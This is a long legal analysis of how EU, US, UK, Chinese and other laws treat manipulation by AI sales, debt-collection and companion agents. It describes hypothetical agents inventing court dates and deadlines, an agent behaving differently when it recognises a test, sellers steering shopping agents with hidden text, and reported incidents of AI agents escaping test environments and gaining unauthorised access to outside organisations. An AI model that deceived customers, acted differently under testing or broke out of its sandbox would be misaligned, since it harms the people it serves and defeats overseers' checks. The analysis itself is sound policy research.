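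The customer's saved email is good evidence that the agent lied, even if investigators can't reproduce the lie. Repeated runs help show whether the agent lied systematically or by accident, and the Commission's allowance for "incidental" manipulation may depend on that. Real messages to other customers are better evidence than reruns because they show what the agent did when nobody was testing it. If the agent can recognise a test, these messages are the only evidence investigators can safely rely on to settle this question.

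Those messages may be scattered. If the shop rents the agent, the shop has the instructions and the customer accounts, while the provider has the record of the agent's steps and its test results. The model's maker (or several makers, as in the matplotlib incident) may hold the text that went in and out of the model. An authority has to match these records by time and customer, and if two clocks differ by a few minutes, it can be unclear whether the agent checked the due date before or after it wrote the email.

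The AI Office can enter premises only in the EU, so it depends on written requests if a provider keeps its logs and staff elsewhere. Under the AI Omnibus, the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a consumer authority investigating the same deception might have to gather the evidence again.

The agent may also have changed by the time the authority investigates. Suppose it sends the false court date in January, its provider replaces the model in March, the customer complains in June and the authority asks for records in September. An order to retain data preserves only what exists in September, and the January model may be gone by then. If the new model never mentions court, there is little left to correct or withdraw. The authority can still seek a fine for January, but it needs the old messages, the agent's instructions at the time and the provider's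 tests of the old model.

A company with incriminating records has some incentive not to cooperate. The multinational in the table could be fined up to €700 million for breaching the ban, but at most €100 million for supplying incomplete information. Daily penalties narrow the difference, since they could reach €500 million over a full year, but they can't recover a log that the company deleted before anyone asked for it.

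Authorities could count missing records against a company that could easily have kept them. That seems fair for a large provider that knew of complaints and still deleted its logs. It would be harsh on a small shop whose agent isn't high-risk, because the Act doesn't require the shop to keep logs. Authorities will probably have to build many of their first cases on customers' own messages and information from insiders.

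### Staff and powers in practice

National authorities will handle most cases involving ordinary sales and debt-collection agents, since few shops or software companies make their own models. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin found that the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states. Complainants and foreign authorities had no official address to write to in the other 19, although a missing entry doesn't prove that a country had done nothing. The day after enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding states that successful enforcement depended on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

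Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that this decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. A company could face a well-staffed authority in one country and none in another. EU data protection law has a "one-stop shop" that requires national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases, whereas under the AI Act one state learns of another's case mainly through the notifications in Article 79.

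The AI Office is small too. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can appoint outside experts and auditors and call on a scientific panel of 60 specialists. It can also charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation, including staff time. Even with these powers, it needs investigators who can read thousands of sales conversations in 24 languages.

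Much of that capacity serves the separate rules on general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office has also been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand information, test a model, require changes, ask for a model's withdrawal in serious cases and impose fines. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a model provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

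These powers don't let the office punish a company because its agent manipulated a customer. To do that, the office has to use its powers over AI systems and prove that the ban's four conditions are met. One incident could still lead to both kinds of case against the same company, for instance if its agent manipulated customers and the company had never properly assessed its model's capacity for manipulation.

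### The enforcement record by December 2026

The AI Office's best-known investigation so far concerns AI models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

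The case is about containing and testing powerful models, not manipulating people. Whether the Act applies is disputed, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act exempts research. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the rules applied. However, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the case suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks.

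By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc adds that formal proceedings could open in December or January. OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, so getting from the incident to formal proceedings was taking at least five months, even with a public admission and an identified victim. A manipulation case would usually start with less evidence, perhaps one customer's complaint about an email.

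If these requests were the first real test of the Act, any earlier decision under Article 5(1)(a) must have attracted little attention. A minor national decision could have gone unnoticed, because the AI Omnibus requires only the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and commitments. Companies therefore have no prominent ruling on how much manipulation or harm an authority will tolerate from an agent.

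## Other EU laws that apply to manipulation by agents

Much of the manipulation that falls outside the ban is still unlawful under other EU laws. The agent that sold 200,000 people a useless €12 warranty may not have caused "significant" harm, but it breached EU consumer law the first time it misled a customer. An authority would normally try consumer law first, then data protection law if the agent had used personal data. Two narrower sets of rules, on disclosing the use of AI and on the design of online platforms, help in some cases. Victims can use product liability law to claim compensation in court.

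| Law | Harm that someone must prove | Who enforces it | Highest fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None | National consumer authorities and courts | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| General Data Protection Regulation | None for a fine | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
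| AI Act, Article 50 | None | Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | None | National coordinators; the Commission for very large platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, or damage to property or data | Courts, when a victim sues | No fine, only compensation |

These laws can apply alongside the ban and each other, so one false court date could bring the furniture shop several proceedings.

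### Consumer law

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority generally has to show that a practice was unfair and likely to change the average consumer's decision about a product. The directive also blacklists some practices, and for these the authority doesn't have to show a likely effect on decisions. One is rushing customers by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. If a shop's AI sales agent does this, the authority needs little more than the message and proof that the deadline was false.

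Intention is a difficult issue under the ban, but it hardly matters here. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer the wrong dates for a bill, and as a result he paid for days of service he no longer wanted. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person and the company hadn't meant to mislead him. The shop therefore can't excuse its agent's lie because nobody planned it or because it happened only once.

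The directive can also cover debt collection. In 2017 the Court applied it to a company that bought unpaid consumer loans and collected the debts. Deciding to make a payment counts as a decision covered by the directive, and threatening action the business can't legally take is a sign of an aggressive practice. An invented court date could therefore breach the directive whether or not the customer loses her flat.

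The directive may also cover companion chatbots that manipulate users into staying longer, even though staying isn't a purchase. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists continuing to use a service among the decisions that the directive has come to cover through interpretation. On that view, the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied could be unfair commercial practices, although they probably cause too little harm for the AI Act's ban to apply.

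The directive protects only consumers dealing with businesses, so it doesn't help a woman whose brother's agent pressures her to sign over a flat. It is also poorly suited to acting against a software company that rents a manipulative agent to hundreds of shops, because it is the shops that deal with consumers. A consumer authority would usually have to act against the shops first, even if the software company's training caused the agent to lie.

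*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by Christoph Busch for the think tank CERRE, finds that EU consumer law assumes the buyer is human. For example, consumers must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, and it is unsettled whether an agent can do this for its user. Many other requirements assume that someone is looking at a screen, so a seller can't meet them if the buyer's agent orders through an API. Busch also points out that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. A seller could exploit this gap by using hidden text to steer visiting agents.

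### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an agent uses information about identifiable people, as almost any agent with customer accounts does. The company must have a legal basis for using the information, use it fairly and tell people what it is doing. Suppose the furniture shop's agent infers from a customer's messages that she panics about deadlines, and uses this to time its offers. This is "profiling", meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The authority can object to the profile or its use without having to prove that the offers changed any of her decisions, so it avoids the hardest question under the ban's third condition.

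The customer also has an unconditional right to stop the shop from using her data for direct marketing, including related profiling. If the agent infers that she is depressed, it is using health data, and the shop would usually need her explicit consent for that. She can claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the distress doesn't have to reach a threshold of seriousness, though she still has to prove it.

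Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a payment plan could be such a decision. A persuasive email is harder to classify as one, because the customer makes the decision herself. However, in their joint guidance on profiling, EU data protection authorities accept that targeted advertising can sometimes have significant effects. They give the example of repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, who may take on more debt as a result.

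The GDPR is most useful against manipulation that depends on knowing the victim. It adds little if an agent tells everyone the same lie about stock levels. It also requires a company to specify in advance what it will use personal data for, which is hard to do honestly when an agent may notice a customer's divorce and find a use for it days later. A shop can limit what its agent stores in memory, but a privacy notice that mentions only "personalised service" would not lead customers to expect this use of their data.

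### What the Italian cases suggest

Italian authorities have used both laws against chatbots. In February 2023 the data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried that an app that intervened in people's moods posed risks to children and the emotionally fragile. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and, at the time of the order, had no way of checking their age. It also found fault with the age checks Luka introduced later.

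On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, announced that it had closed investigations into how clearly DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the chatbot service Nova AI warned consumers that their chatbots could produce false information. All three offered commitments, and the authority closed the cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people buy or register. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing false output, and Nova AI agreed to explain that it only gives access to other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers.

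In both sets of cases, investigators could find much of their evidence on a sign-up page or in a privacy notice. They didn't have to reconstruct conversations or prove that a chatbot had changed anyone's mind. This suggests that authorities prefer breaches they can prove from documents, even when they have deeper concerns. Replika's influence on vulnerable people prompted the first order, but the fine didn't require proof that Replika had manipulated them.

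The cases suggest that consumer and data protection authorities already had the staff, procedures and case law to act, while many countries were still setting up their authorities under the AI Act. They are weaker evidence that authorities prefer these laws to the ban. The Replika order came two years before the ban applied, the competition authority was enforcing the consumer law it is responsible for, and nobody had accused the three chatbot services of manipulation.

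The outcomes also show the limits of this approach. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes would not stop a sales agent from learning to invent deadlines. It could even help the agent's provider because, under the Commission's guidelines on the ban, such warnings count in a company's favour when false output is incidental.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A market surveillance authority only has to show that the disclosure was missing or inadequate, not that anyone believed the agent was human.

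Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people other than the user, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also remind its user that it is an AI at important moments, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

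One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including financial advice, complaints handling and conversations with AI companions. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". The law makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably careful person, but the Commission limits this to cases with almost no doubt. A furniture shop whose customers include elderly people couldn't rely on the exception.

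The shop also can't avoid the duty to disclose by having an employee glance at the agent's emails. It can omit the disclosure only if a human has properly reviewed the emails and sent them as the main person dealing with the customer.

The duty to name the person behind the agent would do more against manipulation than the duty to disclose that it is an AI, because a customer who knows that an agent works for the shop can discount its advice. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind the agent comes from the Commission's non-binding reading, and a provider could argue that this reading goes beyond the text. Even on that reading, an agent doesn't have to reveal its sales target or the commission it earns on sales.

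Article 50(1) also binds only providers. If a shop rents an agent and removes the provider's built-in label, the authority may have to use consumer law against the shop, unless the shop's changes make it a provider too.

### Manipulative design on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it does not require significant harm, but it covers far less. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. Most manipulation of ordinary shoppers therefore falls outside it. Article 25 could still help a small company that sells through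 an online marketplace if the marketplace's agent tricks the company into buying extra advertising.

There is also a dispute about whether the DSA applies to agents at all. It regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people provide. An online platform is an intermediary that stores its users' information and makes it available to the public. When a marketplace builds a shopping agent into its website, the agent is part of the platform's interface, so Article 25 can apply to it. It is much less clear how to treat an independent agent that searches many shops for its user.

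Such an agent resembles an intermediary in that it stores the user's instructions, passes on sellers' offers and stands between buyers and sellers much as a marketplace does. But it also writes its own answers, so the company providing it isn't simply storing someone else's content. According to *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act*, a January 2026 paper by Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVR Verbraucherfragen), it was still unclear how far the DSA covers new forms of AI commerce.

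The dispute over whether an independent agent counts as an intermediary matters less for manipulation than for the DSA's other duties, such as those on illegal content. Even if an agent qualifies because it stores information for its user, Article 25 applies only if the service also makes such information available to the public. A private conversation between an agent and its user doesn't do that.

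### Compensation for victims

None of these laws makes it easy to recover damages when a chatbot contributes to an injury or a death. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, should help. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly includes software, however companies supply it, so OpenAI's argument in the American lawsuits that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would be much weaker in the EU.

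A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was at fault. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. Breaching mandatory safety requirements can also lead a court to presume a defect. A victim could argue that the ban is such a requirement, although it isn't a typical safety standard.

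The directive suits agents in two other ways. When a court decides whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, it must consider the product's ability to learn after release. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the directive, unlike the ban, could apply to the company that developed the model inside an agent.

But the directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses. A customer whom an agent manipulated into a ruinous loan couldn't claim compensation for the loan itself, and psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive still doesn't treat information as a product. A chatbot's provider might argue that the chatbot's words are just information. The better answer is that a tendency to manipulate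 is a defect in how the software works, because an agent's software chooses what to tell a particular person, while a newspaper prints fixed text. Courts will have to decide whether to accept this argument.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. As of December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if they agreed on a text by the end of 2027, companies would not have to comply until about the end of 2028.

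The proposal would keep the directive's general rules but apply them directly in every country. It would also extend a prohibition like Article 25 of the DSA to every business that has an online interface and deals with consumers, which would cover the furniture shop's own website. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade-press report by Dolejš, says the blacklist would have 62 entries, including ten manipulative designs such as creating a false impression of scarcity. The Commission could add further designs without a new law.

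The Commission would also gain the power to investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that companies outside the EU would have to appoint a representative in the EU. That would make it easier to enforce the rules against a firm in Dubai whose agent writes to people in Portugal.

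Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, users would have to choose when they first use an agent whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some (for example, those above a certain price) or let the agent decide alone. They could change this setting at any time. The proposal's definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's, so it may also cover simple shopping programs that follow fixed rules, as Dolejš reports.

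If the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user had chosen. This would settle the case of the man whose agent bought him a poor sofa to earn a commission. Buying the sofa without asking him would itself be a breach, so an authority wouldn't have to work out whether he had made a "decision".

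The rule may influence companies more than users. Disclosing sponsorship made no significant difference in the e-book experiment, and someone whose agent asks for confirmation 25 times a month may soon approve everything without reading. But these interruptions would make an agent that depends on commissions less convenient than one that users pay for, which gives providers a reason to avoid the conflict of interest.

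The proposal has several gaps. Its general prohibition protects "consumers", so it is unclear whether it would cover a seller that manipulates a buyer's agent with hidden text. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health information. An agent that targets people because they are short of money would have to fall under the more general rules. Article 26 also doesn't apply to financial services, even though Akbulut and colleagues found that an AI's persuasion had the largest effects on investment decisions.

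## How laws outside the EU treat manipulative AI

Few countries outside the EU have a general law against manipulative AI. Some have passed laws against particular dangers, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or make children dependent on them. Others rely on consumer law, which treats deception by an AI agent much like deception by a salesperson. The table compares these laws with the EU's ban.

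| Law, with status in December 2026 | Must anyone prove intent? | Harm required | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** Article 5(1)(a), in application | No, on the Commission's reading | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Anyone | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| **Texas:** Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force | Yes | None | Anyone | State attorney general | Up to $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
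| **California:** SB 243, in force | No | An actual injury, to sue | Users of companion chatbots | Injured people, in court | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| **California:** Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | No, but intent triples the maximum | None for prosecutors; actual harm for families | Children | Public prosecutors and families | Up to $15,000 per affected child |
| **US:** Federal Trade Commission Act, in force | No | None for deception; substantial injury for unfairness | Consumers | Federal Trade Commission | Usually no fine for a first breach |
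| **China:** measures on human-like AI, in force | Not for manipulating users | Damage to the user's rights and interests | Users of emotional AI services | Internet regulator and other agencies | Up to 200,000 yuan, and closure of the service |
| **UK:** Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, in force | No | None | Consumers | Competition and Markets Authority | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
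| **South Korea:** AI Basic Act, in force | No ban on manipulation | None | Users of AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| **Brazil:** AI bill, not yet law | Yes, a harmful purpose | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | Anyone | Authorities led by the data protection agency | Up to 2% of Brazilian turnover, capped at 50 million reais |

### Intent in Texas

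Since 1 January 2026, the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* has barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. The section is headed "Manipulation of human behavior", but it omits three of the EU ban's four conditions (a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and harm) and requires intent instead.

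The wording of the Texas law leaves some doubt about whose intent counts, because it requires the "manner" of deployment to aim at something. But the section regulates what "a person" does, so a court will probably look at what the developer or deployer intended. The same chapter prohibits AI systems built with an intent to discriminate, and specifies that unequal results alone don't prove that intent. That makes it hard to argue that lawmakers wanted to punish a company for something its agent had picked up in training.

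Only the attorney general can enforce the law against manipulation, though state agencies can impose extra sanctions on people they license. Victims can't sue under it. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies. The penalty for each violation that a court considers incurable is between $80,000 and $200,000. The law doesn't define "incurable" or specify whether an agent that encouraged 50 people to harm themselves committed one violation or 50.

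A company also has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through its own testing or through feedback from any "person who believes a violation has occurred". Taken literally, the feedback defence would protect a company that first heard of a problem from a dead user's parents, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading. The testing defence is more sensible. Texas's statute gives companies a kind of credit for precautions that they get in the EU only from non-binding guidelines.

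### California's rules on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't prohibit manipulation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

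The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or business operations, so it does not cover the furniture shop's debt-collection agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about whether general-purpose chatbots are covered and when repeated contact with a customer becomes "sustained".

California went much further on 10 September 2026 with a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it even though Raine's parents are suing the company, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing any of the following to a child:

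- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or to have a special understanding of the child
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

These describe tactics, which makes them far easier to apply than the EU's "purposefully manipulative techniques". A prosecutor could find the flattery in the transcripts and ask what the company did to prevent it, without proving that any child made a different decision or came to harm. The EU's ban is also hard to apply when many people each suffer a little, whereas this penalty grows with the number of children. A company that negligently let its chatbot flatter 4,000 of them could owe $20 million (4,000 × $5,000), even if no single child suffered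 much.

Families have a harder task than prosecutors because they must show actual harm to sue, meaning financial harm of more than $1,000 or serious emotional distress.

Adam's Law also turns off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule matters most for manipulation, because an agent without memory of past conversations can't build up pressure over weeks.

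Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how its maker advertises it. They also explain that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. This seems to leave a six-month gap in legal protections for users known to be minors. In January the law deletes SB 243's protections for them, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material, but the replacements don't apply until July.

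### China's rules on emotional AI

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Among the laws in force, they are the closest match to the EU's ban, but they cover only AI that offers continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. They exclude customer service and work assistants unless those also involve this kind of interaction.

Article 8, in the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), prohibits using psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their legitimate rights and interests. Like the EU's ban, it requires a technique that leads to a decision that causes harm. Unlike the EU's ban, it doesn't require the harm to be significant, and the user must be the one harmed. A companion app that manipulated a man into attacking his mother would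 have to be covered by another part of Article 8, such as the rule against inciting crime.

EU law also differs from Chinese law in testing whether the person could still make an informed choice, rather than whether the choice was reasonable. If a companion app tricks a lonely user into a sensible purchase, the Chinese authorities may have no unreasonable decision to object to. China's test also gives officials room to decide what a reasonable person should want, which EU law is mostly designed to avoid.

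Other, more specific articles bar a provider from making psychological control or addiction a goal of its service. The provider must also let users leave when they ask, and may not continue the conversation to hold them back. That rule covers adults as well as children, and it could apply to the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues measured if typing "goodbye" counts as a request to exit.

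Providers also have a duty to rescue, which the EU's ban does not impose. If a provider discovers that a user is suffering a major financial loss or is about to attempt suicide, it must help and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The highest fine under China's rules for AI companions is about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and it applies only to violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. The stronger sanction is an order to close the service. Providers also have to submit a safety assessment before launch, and app stores must check that they have done so. A company in the EU can release a companion app without any such check unless the app counts as high-risk. However, Latham & Watkins think the Chinese measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

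In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (辛, 2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of the measures with laws in New York and California. Xin concluded that American law lets users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. This is a fair description of SB 243, but it fits Adam's Law much less well. Banning excessive flattery also involves a judgement about what a healthy relationship with a chatbot looks like, so California has moved towards China's approach, though only for children.

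### Consumer law in the United States and Britain

An AI sales agent that lies to American consumers is more likely to violate the Federal Trade Commission Act than any state AI law. The act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, whether or not the deception or harm is intended. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

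The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. If an agent sold 200,000 people a useless €12 warranty, the harm would therefore meet the American threshold, though it might not meet the EU's. The FTC wouldn't normally need to prove substantial injury in this case, because the sales were deceptive.

The FTC Act's weakness is its penalties. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach unless a more specific law applies. Otherwise, it has to obtain an order first and can seek fines only if the company violates it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main way of getting consumers' money back. Under a more specific law, the sums can be large. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

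In September 2025, as part of a study, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The FTC confirmed a more serious inquiry in October 2026. It concerned possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (October 2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The reported subjects were safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiry may end up examining what the companies promised their users rather than whether their models manipulate people.

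Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent of the ban. But it kept the substance of EU consumer law, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies for unfair practices without going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €1 billion in Britain, compared with €700 million under the EU's ban. As under EU consumer law, the CMA doesn't have to prove significant harm.

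In its 2026 advice on AI agents, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does just as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This approach is much simpler than the EU's division of duties between providers and deployers. It is hard on a shop that couldn't have known about a flaw in a rented agent, but the shop can protect itself in its contract with the supplier. Its customers also don't have to work out who trained the model.

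Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is concerned about agents with overly broad purposes and access to more personal data than they need. Osmond and Jego object that an agent's purpose can't be too broad by itself, because its developer decides what instructions and tools it gets. They seem right about who is responsible, but the regulator's concern remains because developers often give agents more access than a task requires.

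### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, has no list of prohibited practices. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI and label some AI-generated content, and the makers of the largest models must manage safety risks. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a company's agent discloses that it is an AI and then lies about a deadline, the company may still have met its main duty under this law. South Korea deals with such lies through other laws, including e-commerce rules that have prohibited several manipulative website designs since February 2025.

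Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not yet passed it. The Senate's version would prohibit AI systems whose purpose is to induce people to behave in ways that damage their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than the EU's ban in that it doesn't require a manipulative technique and covers damage to any fundamental right. But the word "purpose" could exclude manipulation that nobody planned, as the wording of the EU's first draft could have. Where a system exploits people's vulnerabilities, the bill does refer to effects as well as objectives.

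### Banned in one place and lawful in the other

Suppose a company releases a companion app it trained to keep users chatting. Nobody at the company wants to harm anyone, but the model learns that users in despair stay longest when it tells them that only it understands them and that their families would be relieved if they died. One of these users attempts suicide.

The app used manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the harm is clearly significant. On the Commission's reading, the EU ban applies if the app distorted the user's decision, even though no human intended the manipulation. The Texas law on manipulation doesn't apply, because the company never aimed to encourage suicide. That might change if the company read transcripts of such conversations and left the app running, but the attorney general would still have to argue that knowing about the danger amounted to aiming to encourage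 suicide.

The app may still be unlawful in Texas on other grounds, and the user could sue for negligence or over a defective product. If the furniture shop's agent operated in Texas and invented a court date, the AI law wouldn't apply, but state debt-collection law prohibits misrepresenting whether a debt is before a court.

Suppose an activist group launches an agent to recruit people to paint slogans on billboards at night. The agent tells them who runs it, what its goal is, and that the act is illegal. Some people agree to take part, and the billboards have to be cleaned afterwards.

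The EU's ban doesn't cover this agent, since it has neither deceived nor manipulated anyone and the damage is slight. The group has broken Texas law by deliberately using an AI system to encourage crime, even if nobody goes on to commit one. EU member states may still punish the group for incitement under their national criminal law, as they would if it hadn't used AI.

The Texas case could instead fail on free speech grounds. The US Constitution protects most advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so. The Texas law also bars any interpretation that restricts free speech. The group would therefore have a serious defence, and the law may prohibit less than its text suggests.

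### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could override both the Texas and the California laws. In the signing statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott called it "unclear what federal law may ultimately say" and told state agencies to protect their federal funding if the federal government barred states from enforcing AI rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and told officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and California passed Adam's Law nine months after Trump's order.

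Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws, but the company promised to rewrite that part (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). In his order, Trump asked for a federal law that would leave state protections for children in place. If Congress followed that approach, Adam's Law would be more likely to survive than the Texas law, which also protects adults.

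### One agent in many countries

A company can build a single agent to meet the strictest rules it faces. This works well for rules about honesty. If the agent can't state a deadline or a stock level without looking it up, the company reduces its legal risk in the EU, Britain and the United States at once, though it loses some sales.

It works less well where rules aim at different things. Adam's Law lets a company avoid checking ages if it applies the children's protections to everyone. But then every user's agent would start without memory and stop after two hours a day, and few people would pay for that. Most companies will probably check ages and run two versions.

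Companies can't sensibly apply some countries' rules worldwide. China requires emotional AI services to collect an emergency contact or similar information from users, while EU data protection law allows a company to collect only what it needs. China also prohibits content that contradicts "socialist core values", so a company that followed this rule worldwide would censor users outside China too.

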